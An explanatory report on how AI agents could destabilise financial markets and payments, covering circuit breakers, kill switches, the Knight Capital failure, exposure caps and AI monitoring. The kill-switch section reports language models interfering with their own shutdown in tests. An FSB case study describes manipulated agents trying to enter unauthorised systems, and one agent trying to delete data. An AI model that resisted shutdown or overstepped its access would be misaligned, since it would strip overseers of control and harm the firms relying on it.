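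Often the agents need only a total, as the old clearing houses did. Suppose three funds hold 10, 20 and 30 of a bond. Fund A secretly picks a large random number, say 570, adds its 10 and passes on 580. Fund B adds 20 and Fund C adds 30, making 630. Fund A subtracts its secret number and announces the total, 60. No fund has learned another's position, although A and C could work out B's if they shared the numbers they saw. More elaborate cryptography can make that kind of cheating harder.

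Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that the authorities use *federated learning*, in which each firm trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. This would help a central bank learn how firms behave without collecting their records.

Both methods keep the data secret but don't check that they are true. If Fund B adds 5 instead of 20, the total is wrong and nobody notices. A depository or custodian that already holds the bonds could certify each fund's number, much as FRAIL's program certified balances, but it could not easily certify what the fund intends to do next.

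### Can talks finish before the run does?

FRAIL gave agents time to negotiate before the bank could become insolvent. In each round, agents could commit to promises before deciding whether to withdraw, and the bank could pay out no more than a quarter of its original deposits. The earliest it could become insolvent was the third round, after agents had had three chances to commit. Each round requires at least two answers from every depositor's model. If each answer takes 30 seconds, three rounds take at least three minutes, and simpler software could move the money in that time.

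Agents could avoid this race by making their promises in advance. A savings account might pay slightly more interest in return for a clause locking part of the balance whenever withdrawals from the bank exceed 10% in an hour. A mediator can also prepare its plan long before anyone needs it. Either way, the agents would have nothing left to negotiate once the run began. But as with any freeze, customers might withdraw their money just before it takes effect, so the clause should cover money that is already hard to move or have a trigger that customers cannot predict.

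The other option is to slow the run until the agents have finished negotiating. A three-minute pause might be long enough for the agents, but a person at each firm who has to approve its agent's commitments would need much longer.

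## Do trading halts and off switches contain a failure?

Trading halts can contain a price collapse on an exchange, mainly by giving buyers time to arrive. They don't remove the reason people are selling, and a badly designed halt can make people sell sooner. An off switch can stop a single faulty program, but nobody has shown how one would work on AI agents across a whole market. Failures in payments and deposits are even harder to contain, because there is no falling price to trigger a halt.

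### Three ways to stop trading

US share markets use price bands, market-wide circuit breakers and kill switches.

A *price band* applies to one security. Central data processors continuously calculate each share's average price over the past five minutes and publish limits above and below it, set at 5% for most large companies. If the average is $100, no US exchange may execute a trade below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at a limit for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which every other exchange must observe.

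Because the limits follow the average, they catch sudden jumps but not steady slides. A share that falls by 1% a minute trades roughly 3% below its recent average, so it never reaches the limit, even though it loses about a quarter of its value in half an hour.

A *market-wide circuit breaker* stops trading in US shares, share options and index futures for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close. A fall of 13% stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m. The exchanges' rules make the halt automatic, so no official has to decide on it during a panic.

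These thresholds date from 2013. At the time of the 2010 flash crash, the first level was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and it didn't apply so late in the afternoon. Today's rule would have halted trading for 15 minutes that day, because the S&P 500 was down 8.58% at one point, but the halt would have covered much of the recovery as well as the end of the crash.

A *kill switch* cancels the unfilled orders of one program or firm and blocks new ones. The firm, its broker or the exchange may control it. EU and British rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one.

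| | What triggers it | Who controls it | How other venues follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price band** | One security moves too far from its recent average | Listing exchange, under a common rule | All must observe the pause |
| **Market-wide circuit breaker** | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | Automatic, under exchange rules | Shares, options and index futures stop together |
| **Kill switch** | A person's decision or a preset loss limit | Firm, broker or exchange | Someone must stop the orders at each venue |

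A failure at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, shows why kill switches are useful. On 1 August 2012, the firm's faulty software traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. While looking for the fault, staff removed working code from other servers, which made the problem worse. A switch that stopped all of Knight's orders after five minutes would have prevented most of the loss, even if nobody had yet understood the cause.

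A kill switch stops a firm's orders but doesn't remove the risk the firm has already taken. Suppose a firm has bought $500 million of shares and sold $300 million of futures as a hedge when somebody presses the switch. The remaining $200 million of shares is unhedged, so a 3% fall in the market costs the firm $6 million. If the firm was also one of the market's main buyers, the switch removes its orders when other traders may most need them.

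### What happened in 2020, 2015 and 2016

The US market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020 as investors reacted to the pandemic. The previous market-wide halt had been in October 1997, under older rules.

| Date in March 2020 | Start of halt, New York time | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
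| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because the pandemic had made many companies less valuable and no pause could change that. Trading resumed in an orderly way after each halt, and the market didn't reach the 13% level on any of the days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, although exchanges have some interest in finding that their own rules worked.

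Share prices reached their low on 23 March, the day the Federal Reserve said it would buy as many government bonds as necessary and help companies borrow. This support therefore probably ended the selling, and the halts only helped keep the market orderly until then.

The leverage example from earlier, in which indebted funds have to sell as prices fall, shows why a halt triggered at 7% has a limited effect. With a multiplier of 0.8, an initial 2% fall grows to 10%, passing 7% in the sixth round of selling. If the halt then brings in enough buyers to lower the multiplier to 0.4, the total fall is about 7.8% instead of 10%, so even a very successful halt prevents only about a fifth of the fall. A lower threshold would help more but would also stop trading on many days when nothing was wrong.

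Single-stock pauses worked less well on 24 August 2015. Worries about China had pushed US index futures to their overnight limit before the stock market opened, and many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late. The price bands then triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 securities that day. The S&P 500 was down about 5% at its lowest, so the market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered.

Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which usually own a basket of shares. Normally a fund's price stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than the basket and sell the shares in the basket. That morning some of those shares were not trading, so traders often couldn't value the basket or sell what was in it, and many stopped buying the funds. Vanguard's consumer staples fund fell by 32% at one point, although the shares it owned had fallen by only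 about 9%.

The bands then hindered the recovery. If a fund reopened at a panic price, the new limits were centred on that price, so a quick return to a sensible value counted as an excessive rise and caused another pause. Exchanges have since changed how trading resumes. Other venues now wait for the listing exchange to hold an auction, and the permitted price range widens in steps until buyers and sellers can agree.

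China's experience was worse still. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% shortly after lunch, and about seven minutes after trading resumed it was down 7%. On 7 January, the further fall took about two minutes, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the rule the next day.

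The two thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, an investor in China knew that if the market fell another 2 percentage points, she couldn't sell until the next day. In the US, the second halt comes after a further fall of 6 points and lasts only 15 minutes. But the breaker wasn't the only cause of the falls in China. The currency was weakening, and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to end that week. On 11 January, with no breaker in force, Shanghai's main index lost another 5.3%.

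### Selling before the door closes

China's securities regulator said that the breaker had produced a *magnet effect*, in which traders sell early because they expect a halt and so bring it closer. Suppose the market is 6% down and a fund must sell before the end of the day. It gets 94 if it sells now. If it waits, it expects 95 without a halt but only 90 if it has to sell after one. With a probability *q* of a halt, waiting is better only if

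95(1 − *q*) + 90*q* > 94, that is, *q* < 0.2.

So a one-in-five chance of a halt is enough to make the fund sell, and each sale raises that chance for the other funds. This is another form of the hold-or-sell game. Because the threshold is published, the funds can tell when a halt is close.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by the economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, shows that the effect doesn't require panic. Their model has optimistic and pessimistic investors, and the optimists borrow money to buy more shares. Borrowing is reasonably safe as long as they can sell quickly when bad news arrives. They can't sell during a halt, so they must repay their debts before one begins. The buyers are the pessimists, who will pay only what they think the shares are worth.

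A simplified version shows how large this effect can be. The market closed at 100 yesterday. After some bad news, optimists with 80% of the wealth think it is worth 98, and pessimists with the other 20% think it is worth 93. Without a circuit breaker, the price is roughly

0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 93 = 97.

With a halt at 93, a price that would have fallen 3% can fall 7% instead, because the optimists have to sell what they bought with borrowed money before the market closes. In the model, the pessimists set the price at the halt no matter how little of the wealth they hold, so a circuit breaker can do the most damage when nearly everyone is optimistic.

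However, the model's assumptions bias it against halts. It assumes that a halted market never reopens, which is much more frightening than a 15-minute pause. It also leaves out the main reasons for having a circuit breaker, which are mistaken orders, false news and buyers who need time to notice a bargain.

Evidence from real markets is mixed. In Taiwan, where shares had daily price limits, David Cho and colleagues found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak signs that they fell faster near the lower one. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found that traders hurried to trade before the US halt of October 1997 closed the market early for the day. The working group on March 2020 found no significant magnet effect.

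These studies have difficulty isolating the effect of a price limit. A price near its limit has usually fallen because many people are selling, and they may keep selling even without the limit. Researchers need to compare the fall with an equally bad one in a market without limits, and such comparisons are rare. Still, the pattern is roughly what the theory predicts, since investors have much more reason to rush when they could be locked in for the rest of the day than when they face a wait of a few minutes.

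Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin found that individual New York shares were 50% to 115% more volatile on the first full day of trading after a halt than in similar periods without one. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied the pauses that US exchanges introduced after 2010. Compared with no pause, these broke short-term price trends and helped the market find a new price, but also increased volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices. So pauses may be better at stopping a mistaken price from causing further mistakes than at calming traders.

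AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect, because they can estimate the chance of a halt continuously and act as soon as it passes 20%. If many agents use the same model, their estimates may all pass 20% at the same time. But agents could also learn that prices often bounce back after a false alarm, and buy just above the price that triggers a halt.

### When one market stops and another doesn't

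A halt in one market can push the selling into another. Suppose two exchanges trade the same asset, and 60% of the buyers are on the first. With both open, each billion sold lowers the price by 0.1%. If the first exchange closes and the sellers move but the buyers don't, the other 40% of buyers must absorb everything, so each billion lowers the price by

0.1% ÷ 0.4 = 0.25%.

In the leverage example, this raises the multiplier from 0.4 to 1, so each fall is as large as the one before. The first exchange reports an orderly halt while the crash gets worse on another exchange.

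On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in individual shares that were moving too fast, but other exchanges carried on, and orders went to venues with very few buyers. Stopping one market alone can also help, since a five-second pause in Chicago futures trading that afternoon coincided with prices starting to recover. The pause probably helped because the selling had started in that market.

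A presidential commission on the crash of October 1987 argued that shares, options and index futures are really one market, so US exchanges now halt them together. Coordinating halts across borders is harder. When trading stopped in Shanghai in January 2016, investors could still sell Chinese index futures in Singapore. European and British exchanges mostly set their own limits for each security and have no common index-based halt like the American one. Crypto exchanges have no shared halt either.

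Even a perfectly coordinated halt stops only trades, and debts still fall due. If a clearing house calls margin during the halt, a member can't sell shares to pay it. A bank will usually lend the member the money for 15 minutes but may be less willing to lend it overnight, so a halt meant to protect the market can make a clearing member default.

### A switch for faulty AI

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that the Bank's simulation work could explore "whether guardrails are needed, analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". These would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* called such measures "under consideration" and described a potential shift towards special rules for AI. The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI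 agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) noted that she had not proposed any specific rules. The Next Web's account is closer to her words, since she raised the guardrails as a question for research.

The Bank seems to have said little since about how such a switch would work. At the end of September its governor, Andrew Bailey, published an article on the risks of advanced AI. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) presented it as a call for an off switch. According to The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026), Bailey wanted rigorous testing before and after models are released, and "credible points of intervention", with formal regulation perhaps to follow. He was discussing advanced AI in general, so his remarks may have little to do with trading. Business Quarter's account of the Financial Policy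 Committee's November assessment does not mention a switch.

The biggest open question is what the switch would turn off. Existing price-based circuit breakers can stop all trading, whatever caused the fall. Stopping only the AI agents could easily make things worse, though it sounds more precise. In the version of the leverage example where a 2% fall grows to 10%, the result of stopping them would depend on what they were doing.

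| What the AI agents do for each 1% fall | Total fall with agents on | Total fall with agents off |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 2 billion | 3.3% | 10% |
| Sell 1 billion | No limit | 10% |

An off switch protects the market if the agents are mostly selling, but triples the fall if they are mostly buying. An official would have to know within minutes which they were doing, and agents can switch between buying and selling during the afternoon.

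Stopping only the faulty model would avoid this problem, but someone must first identify it. In 2010, investigators needed months to reconstruct one afternoon of trading, and no single trigger was ever found for the 2014 jump in US government bonds. British and EU exchanges must record which algorithm was behind an order, but that label doesn't show whether the algorithm uses a language model, which company made it, or whether it is misbehaving.

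For years, the New York Stock Exchange restricted one class of automated trading, program trades, which are orders for baskets of at least 15 stocks worth $1 million or more. When the market moved by about 2% in a day, traders placing these orders could sell a stock only after its price had risen and buy only after it had fallen. The exchange dropped the rule in November 2007 because it did little to reduce volatility. That is weak evidence against an off switch for AI, since the rule applied to a different kind of trading. But a modern version would face the same difficulty, because people can often place similar orders through a route the rule doesn't cover.

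Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics listed four objections to kill switches six months before Breeden's speech, in his slides *AI and financial stability* (2025). He states each in a few words, without evidence, so most of the argument has to come from examples.

Danielsson's first objection is that firms depend on the systems. A bank whose AI checks payments for fraud can't simply turn it off, because it would then have to let every payment through unchecked or hold them all. He also argues that AI becomes essential gradually, as it performs well on simple tasks, so a firm may come to depend on it before anyone has decided that it should. This is mainly a warning about the future, since few British financial firms now let agents execute trades or start payments. Those that do can still turn their agents off, and preserving that ability now would be much easier than rebuilding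 it later.

The second objection is that a shutdown may cause more disruption than it prevents, as in the first row of the table. Members of an expert group on AI run jointly by the Bank of England and the FCA raised a similar worry in February 2026. They gave the example of a switch that stops one system and thereby holds up payments across the financial system (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). The members come from banks, technology companies and universities, and their views are not Bank policy.

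Danielsson's third point is that AI systems interact across institutions, so stopping one doesn't stop the others from reacting to it. Suppose Bank A turns off the agent that manages its credit lines. Bank B's agent gets no reply, and may treat the silence as a sign of trouble and cut A's credit. A fairly simple remedy is for A's system to send a standard message when it stops, saying that the stop is precautionary and when a person will take over. B would have to believe the message, but without one it has no information about why A stopped replying.

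The last objection is that an AI system may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it. Human traders already do a mild version of this when they rush to trade before an expected halt, which is called the magnet effect. An AI system might go further and act to avoid being stopped. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with their own shutdown in artificial tests. Nobody has reported this in a trading system, but the possibility is a good reason for the exchange or the bank to hold the switch, outside the system it is meant to stop.

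Members of the consortium worried that agents may act too fast for kill switches and circuit breakers. This is convincing for a switch that a person has to press, but less so for automatic halts, since the one in Chicago in 2010 took effect in the middle of the plunge. The length of a halt may need more thought. Fifteen minutes is enough for people to make phone calls and check the news, but agents can reconsider in seconds, and if nothing has changed they will probably reach the same conclusion. A pause for agents is useful mainly if somebody uses it to correct a false headline, find more buyers or change an agent's instructions.

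Some consortium members questioned whether AI creates a new problem here, since markets have used trading algorithms for years. Others replied that AI systems operate at a larger scale and don't always respond to the same input in the same way. Because of this unpredictability, a firm can't be sure that a program that behaved well in yesterday's test of an off switch will do so today.

### Halting payments and deposits

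The main difficulty with halts outside exchanges is deciding what should trigger them. A share has a public price, but a deposit is worth its face value until the bank fails. The trigger could instead be the amount of money leaving the bank, but money also leaves for many harmless reasons, such as paydays, tax deadlines and house purchases.

False alarms would therefore be common. Suppose a halt applies whenever withdrawals pass a level that a healthy bank reaches in only one hour out of 10,000. A hundred banks open around the clock operate for a combined 876,000 hours a year, so they would have about 88 false alarms. If there is one real run a year, only about one alarm in 89 would be genuine. A false alarm on an exchange delays traders by a few minutes, but at a bank it could stop someone's wages from being paid, and the news that the bank had frozen withdrawals might start the run that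 the halt was meant to prevent.

US money market funds, which companies use much like bank accounts, provide evidence on this. Under rules from 2014, some of these funds could charge investors for leaving or block withdrawals for up to ten business days if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, investors pulled about 30% of the money out of the main funds for institutions within two weeks. Lei Li and colleagues found that investors withdrew money faster from funds closer to the 30% line, even though no fund blocked withdrawals. This is probably the clearest real-world example of a magnet effect, and the trigger was the kind a deposit halt would need. US regulators abolished the blocking rule in 2023.

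Stopping a bank's outgoing payments can also leave other banks short of cash. Suppose a bank normally sends and receives £5 billion an hour, and a kill switch stops its outgoing payments for two hours. If the other banks keep paying it, the bank collects £10 billion that they had expected to get back. They can protect themselves by holding back payments to it, but then the stoppage spreads. A payment halt therefore has to stop money going in as well as out, or let the most urgent payments through in both directions.

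European law already lets authorities suspend a failing bank's payments, including withdrawals of deposits, until midnight at the end of the next business day. The power doesn't cover what the bank owes to payment systems, clearing houses or central banks, because suspending those payments could spread the failure. But officials must first decide that the bank is failing or likely to fail. That takes longer than detecting that a price has hit the limit for a trading halt, and a run by AI agents could be over before officials decide.

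Halting only agents would do less harm than halting everyone, because customers could still pay their rent themselves. According to the Bank of England's minutes of the consortium's June meeting, one member suggested that AI agents that drive customers' behaviour on a large scale need stronger controls, including kill switches. A commercial bank would need to tell agents from customers, and customers might rush to withdraw by hand once their agents stopped. But even a run as fast as Silicon Valley Bank's takes people about a day, so stopping agents that could withdraw the money in minutes would give the central bank more time to lend.

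The members also distinguished failures that everyone can see from those that nobody notices at first. An outage can spread within minutes, whereas similar errors at many firms may build up slowly. If ten banks' agents all slightly underestimate the same risk, no price jumps and no withdrawals surge, so nothing triggers a halt. Finding such errors requires regularly comparing what the agents at different banks are doing. The Bank of England expected to publish the consortium's final conclusions later in 2026.

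## What keeps one firm's AI system from disabling a key institution?

Hard limits on how much a program can trade, pay or owe do most to keep one firm's AI system from disabling a key institution. Some are inside the firm, and others are at the exchange, payment system or clearing house. They work well against a single runaway system if they stop it automatically, but they protect much less against many systems that each stay within their limits but together cause harm. The best-documented failure of such limits was at Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

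### Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router had once used a function called Power Peg, which had a counter that stopped it when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

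In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg without a working counter and kept sending orders to fill customer orders that were already complete. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The loss on these positions was so large that investors had to rescue the firm with $400 million within a week.

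Knight had several chances to stop this sooner. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a screen that gave no alarm, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

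These gaps broke Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which had applied for more than a year. It requires US brokers to have controls that block orders that would take them past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes or duplicates. Knight had no automatic firm-wide limit and did not compare the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. It also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Yet one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies, so the firm knew how to build one. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

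### How much a cap would have saved

Knight's unwanted positions added up to $6.65 billion, so they grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, and the firm lost about 7 cents on each dollar. With a cap in place, the loss would have depended on the size of the cap and on how long the router kept trading after reaching it:

loss ≈ (cap + $2.5 million × seconds of delay) × 7%.

| How the firm enforces a $100 million cap | Delay | Final position | Loss |
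|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks each order before it leaves | None | $100 million | $7 million |
| A program stops the router after an alarm | 5 seconds | $113 million | $8 million |
| A person notices and stops the router | 10 minutes | $1.6 billion | $112 million |

Knight's own limit of $2 million would have stopped the router in about a second, and the firm would have lost around $140,000. But a limit that low might also have blocked ordinary business, since the account held positions from several sources. The estimates assume that the positions grew steadily and that each dollar of them lost the same amount. They probably overstate the losses under a cap, because a small position is easier to sell.

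A cap must also count orders the firm has sent that are still unfilled, which Knight's limits did not do. Suppose a program with a $100 million cap holds $90 million of shares and has orders to buy another $30 million waiting at an exchange. If the check counts only completed trades, it will allow another $10 million in orders, and the position could reach $130 million.

Caps suit AI agents well because nobody has to understand why the agent is trading. The cap has to be outside the agent, where the agent can't raise it. It should also cover the whole firm, because otherwise ten agents could each stop at $100 million while the firm's total reaches $1 billion.

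The total can also be a problem for the market when the agents belong to different firms. If 100 firms' agents each sell $100 million of the same shares, they sell a total of $10 billion. In the thinner market of the leverage example, each billion sold lowers the price by 0.2%, so these sales lower it by 2%. Forced sales by indebted funds can then turn this into a 10% fall, even though every cap has worked and no firm has received an alarm.

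### Tests and signatures

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading are more specific than the American rule. They have applied in their current form since January 2018, and Britain largely kept them after Brexit. A firm must check the price, value and size of each order before sending it, and cap the number of messages its programs send. Another control switches a program off after it has repeated the same strategy a set number of times, until a designated member of staff restarts it. This control would probably have stopped Power Peg early. Firms must also monitor their trading in real time, with alarms that sound within five seconds.

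The same rules require a firm to test a new program away from the live market and then introduce it under tight limits. The tests should show that the program won't contribute to disorderly trading and will still work under stress. This testing requirement comes closest to dealing with joint failures, but a firm can't test its program against its competitors' programs because those are secret. It can replay old prices, but the other traders in a replay don't react to the program.

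Tests can easily miss rare mistakes as well. Suppose an AI agent makes a dangerous mistake in one decision out of 10,000. The chance that 1,000 tests find nothing is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

If the agent then makes 10,000 decisions a day, the mistake will happen about once a day on average. The agent may also change after it passes its tests. In its final guidance on AI, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) warns that agents can behave differently once they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A firm therefore has to repeat its tests after each such change, even if the underlying model is the same.

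Holding a named person responsible for a system gives that person a reason to question it closely. The chief executive of a US broker must certify each year that its controls comply with the market access rule. British firms must certify each year that whoever approves the use of a trading algorithm is fit for the job. But certification is only as reliable as the checks behind it. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, without noticing that it left out the certification that the controls complied. Knight's reviews had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. When another system lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by trading on test data, Knight fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

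A manager's responsibility also ends with her own firm. She can explain why her agent sold, but she had no way to know that 99 other firms' agents would sell on the same day.

### Limits at the payment system and the clearing house

Key institutions decide who may connect to them, and usually require members to have enough capital, pass technical tests and show that they can keep operating in an emergency. A fund's AI agent normally reaches an exchange through a member, which has to check the orders and take responsibility for the trades. Before the market access rule, some US brokers let customers send orders in the brokers' names without any checks, a practice known as naked access.

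Payment systems also cap what a member can owe. In Britain's Faster Payments system, which handles most transfers made in banking apps, each bank has a limit on how much more it can send than it receives between settlements, and it sets aside the same amount in cash at the Bank of England. Suppose the cap is £200 million, and a faulty agent sends £50 million a minute while £10 million a minute comes in. The bank's debt grows by £40 million a minute, so after five minutes the system rejects further payments. The receiving banks still get everything they are owed, because the cash set aside covers the debt.

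But the faulty bank's customers can't pay anyone either until the bank settles its debt or sets aside more cash. If the bank is large, this alone could interrupt services that many people need. A separate £50 million cap on the agent would prevent this, because the agent would stop after one minute and leave at least £150 million for everyone else's payments.

CHAPS, the British system for large payments, asks members to send set shares of their payments by set times of the day. This rule addresses the problem of banks paying too late because each is waiting for the others, which a cap on outgoing money does not. Unlike most of the safeguards here, it deals with a coordination failure directly, since each bank knows that the others have to pay early too.

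Clearing houses limit the damage from one member mainly through margin. Under international principles from 2012, margin should cover at least 99% of likely price moves over the time it takes to close a member's positions. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the London clearing house LCH closed out interest rate contracts with a face value of $9 trillion and used only about a third of Lehman's margin. If the margin runs out, the clearing house turns to its default fund. Together, these resources must cover the failure of the clearing house's largest member in extreme conditions, or of its two largest if the clearing house is important in several countries.

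Several similar failures at once could still exhaust the margin and the default fund. Suppose five members' AI systems have all bought the same bond, and a sharp fall in its price would cost each member 30 more than its margin. The default fund holds 60, enough to cover any two of them. If all five fail, the losses beyond margin total 150 and the fund is 90 short, even though each member had posted all the margin the clearing house asked for.

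The economist Albert Menkveld has argued that clearing houses should watch for such crowded positions. *CoMargin* (2017), by Jorge Cruz Lopez, Jeffrey Harris and colleagues, proposes basing each member's margin on what it could lose when other members are also in trouble. In the example, an extra 18 from each of the five would cover the missing 90. A clearing house can do this better than any single firm because it can see all its members' positions, although it can't see what they hold at other clearing houses.

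Higher margin guards against one member's failure, but it can also put pressure on all the others. In March 2020, when cash was already scarce, clearing houses worldwide raised their initial margin by about $300 billion. Members that have to find the money quickly may sell assets to get it. It is therefore better to require extra margin for crowded positions while markets are calm.

### The FSB's twelve practices

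The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from June, set out 12 practices for firms that use AI. The final version followed on 15 October. The draft suggests that firms list actions an AI agent may never take, give each agent its own identity, and allow it only the access it needs for its task. For payments, it suggests that firms require human approval above a certain value, sometimes from two people, and prevent agents from sending instructions directly to payment systems.

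An agent can easily get around a value threshold, even unintentionally. If payments above £1 million need approval, an agent that sends 100 payments of £990,000 moves £99 million without approval. The firm also needs a limit on the hourly or daily total.

The draft recommends that firms prepare for incidents by rehearsing AI failures and sharing details of near misses as well as actual harm. It mentions a British library of scenarios whose 2026 edition includes a criminal using AI agents to get past a firm's controls and create staff accounts. When an agent misbehaves, the firm can sometimes hand the work back to people in stages instead of turning the agent off completely.

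The final version is stricter on agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. It also drops the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This seems wise, because a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may expect it to use common sense when instructions have gaps. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes one of the report's case studies, in which a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

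The practices are not binding, so a firm that ignores them breaks no rule unless its national supervisor has a similar one. The law firm Skadden says in its guide to the draft, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), that they are still likely to influence supervisors. The GFMA (2026), a global association of banks and securities firms, argued against turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. The case studies would indeed make poor rules, because they describe particular firms. But Knight neglected a binding rule for more than a year, and voluntary practices are unlikely to do better. A cap on what an agent can pay out is probably the best candidate for a binding rule, because a supervisor can check it easily and regulators already require similar limits for trading programs.

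The draft practices mostly concern what happens inside one firm. Foveal Risk Advisory objected in its consultation response that the practice on human oversight covers how an institution monitors its own agents, but not what happens when one of them affects a customer's payment rights. The draft does suggest testing how agents interact with other agents, before and after a firm deploys them. A bank can do this with its own payment and treasury agents, but testing them against another bank's agents would need a shared test environment and probably a regulator to run it.

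### What could replace human approval

Simple arithmetic supports Breeden's view that a person can't realistically approve everything an agent does. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and each check takes 30 seconds, the checks take 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. The FSB doesn't ask for a person to check every payment. If only 1% of the payments need approval, one person can review them in 50 minutes, but it remains unclear what would protect the other 99%.

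Even the 1% may get little scrutiny, because people who see a hundred correct payments tend to approve the next one. The FSB's draft suggests investigating cases where staff always accept an agent's recommendations. A firm could also add a few deliberately wrong payments to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

For everything else, hard limits are the most dependable substitute because applying them takes no judgement. A bank can let an agent pay only approved recipients, up to a daily total, and block all other payments. This works for suppliers' invoices but less well for trading, where an order can stay within every limit and still be a very bad trade.

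A second AI system could review such orders. The FSB's draft says that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or performed by AI, though people remain accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* links this advice to the limits of human review at scale. The second system helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 decisions. A monitor that misses 10% of these mistakes cuts the rate of uncaught mistakes to one in 10,000. But if the monitor uses the same model and misses 80% of them, the rate only falls to one in 1,250. The monitor should therefore use a different model or fixed rules, and check the original data instead of the agent's account of it.

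Another option is to delay payments. The agent can order a payment without approval, but the money leaves an hour later, so a person has time to cancel it. British banks can already hold a payment for about three extra days if they suspect fraud. An hour's delay hardly matters for an invoice, but it could be far too long for a margin call.

Unlike the other substitutes, delays also help when many agents act together. If large transfers by agents to new accounts have to wait an hour, a bank facing a run can see how much money is about to leave and has an hour to borrow from the central bank.

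### Customers' agents at the bank's door

A bank can limit its own agents, but it has much less control over an agent that a customer gets from a technology company. It can't test that agent, read its instructions or find out when its maker changes the model. An agent that logs in with a customer's password also looks much like a thief who has stolen it, and if the bank mistakes a thief for an agent, it may have to refund the payment. For these reasons, some large American banks have blocked or restricted outside agents.

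But banks also profit from keeping agents out. Suppose customers have £10 billion in accounts that pay 1% while a rival bank pays 4%. Because customers leave their money where it is, the first bank saves up to £300 million a year in interest, which it could lose if agents moved the money. A bank that blocks outside agents and offers its own assistant can also steer customers towards its own products. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a ban protects customers' money or the bank's profits.

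Britain and the EU have dealt with a similar dispute over budgeting apps and other services that connect to bank accounts. Since 2018, banks there have had to give authorised firms access to an account if the customer agrees, and the banks may refuse only for objective reasons such as suspected fraud. The firms identify themselves, so the bank knows it isn't dealing with the customer directly. In the United States, the consumer finance regulator issued a rule on access to account data in October 2024, but banking groups sued and the regulator began to rewrite it.

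The same approach could work for agents. A bank would have to admit any agent that can prove who made it and what the customer has agreed to, and would apply the same published limits to all agents, including its own assistant. This would answer most of the competition objection and still let the bank shut out an agent it can't identify.

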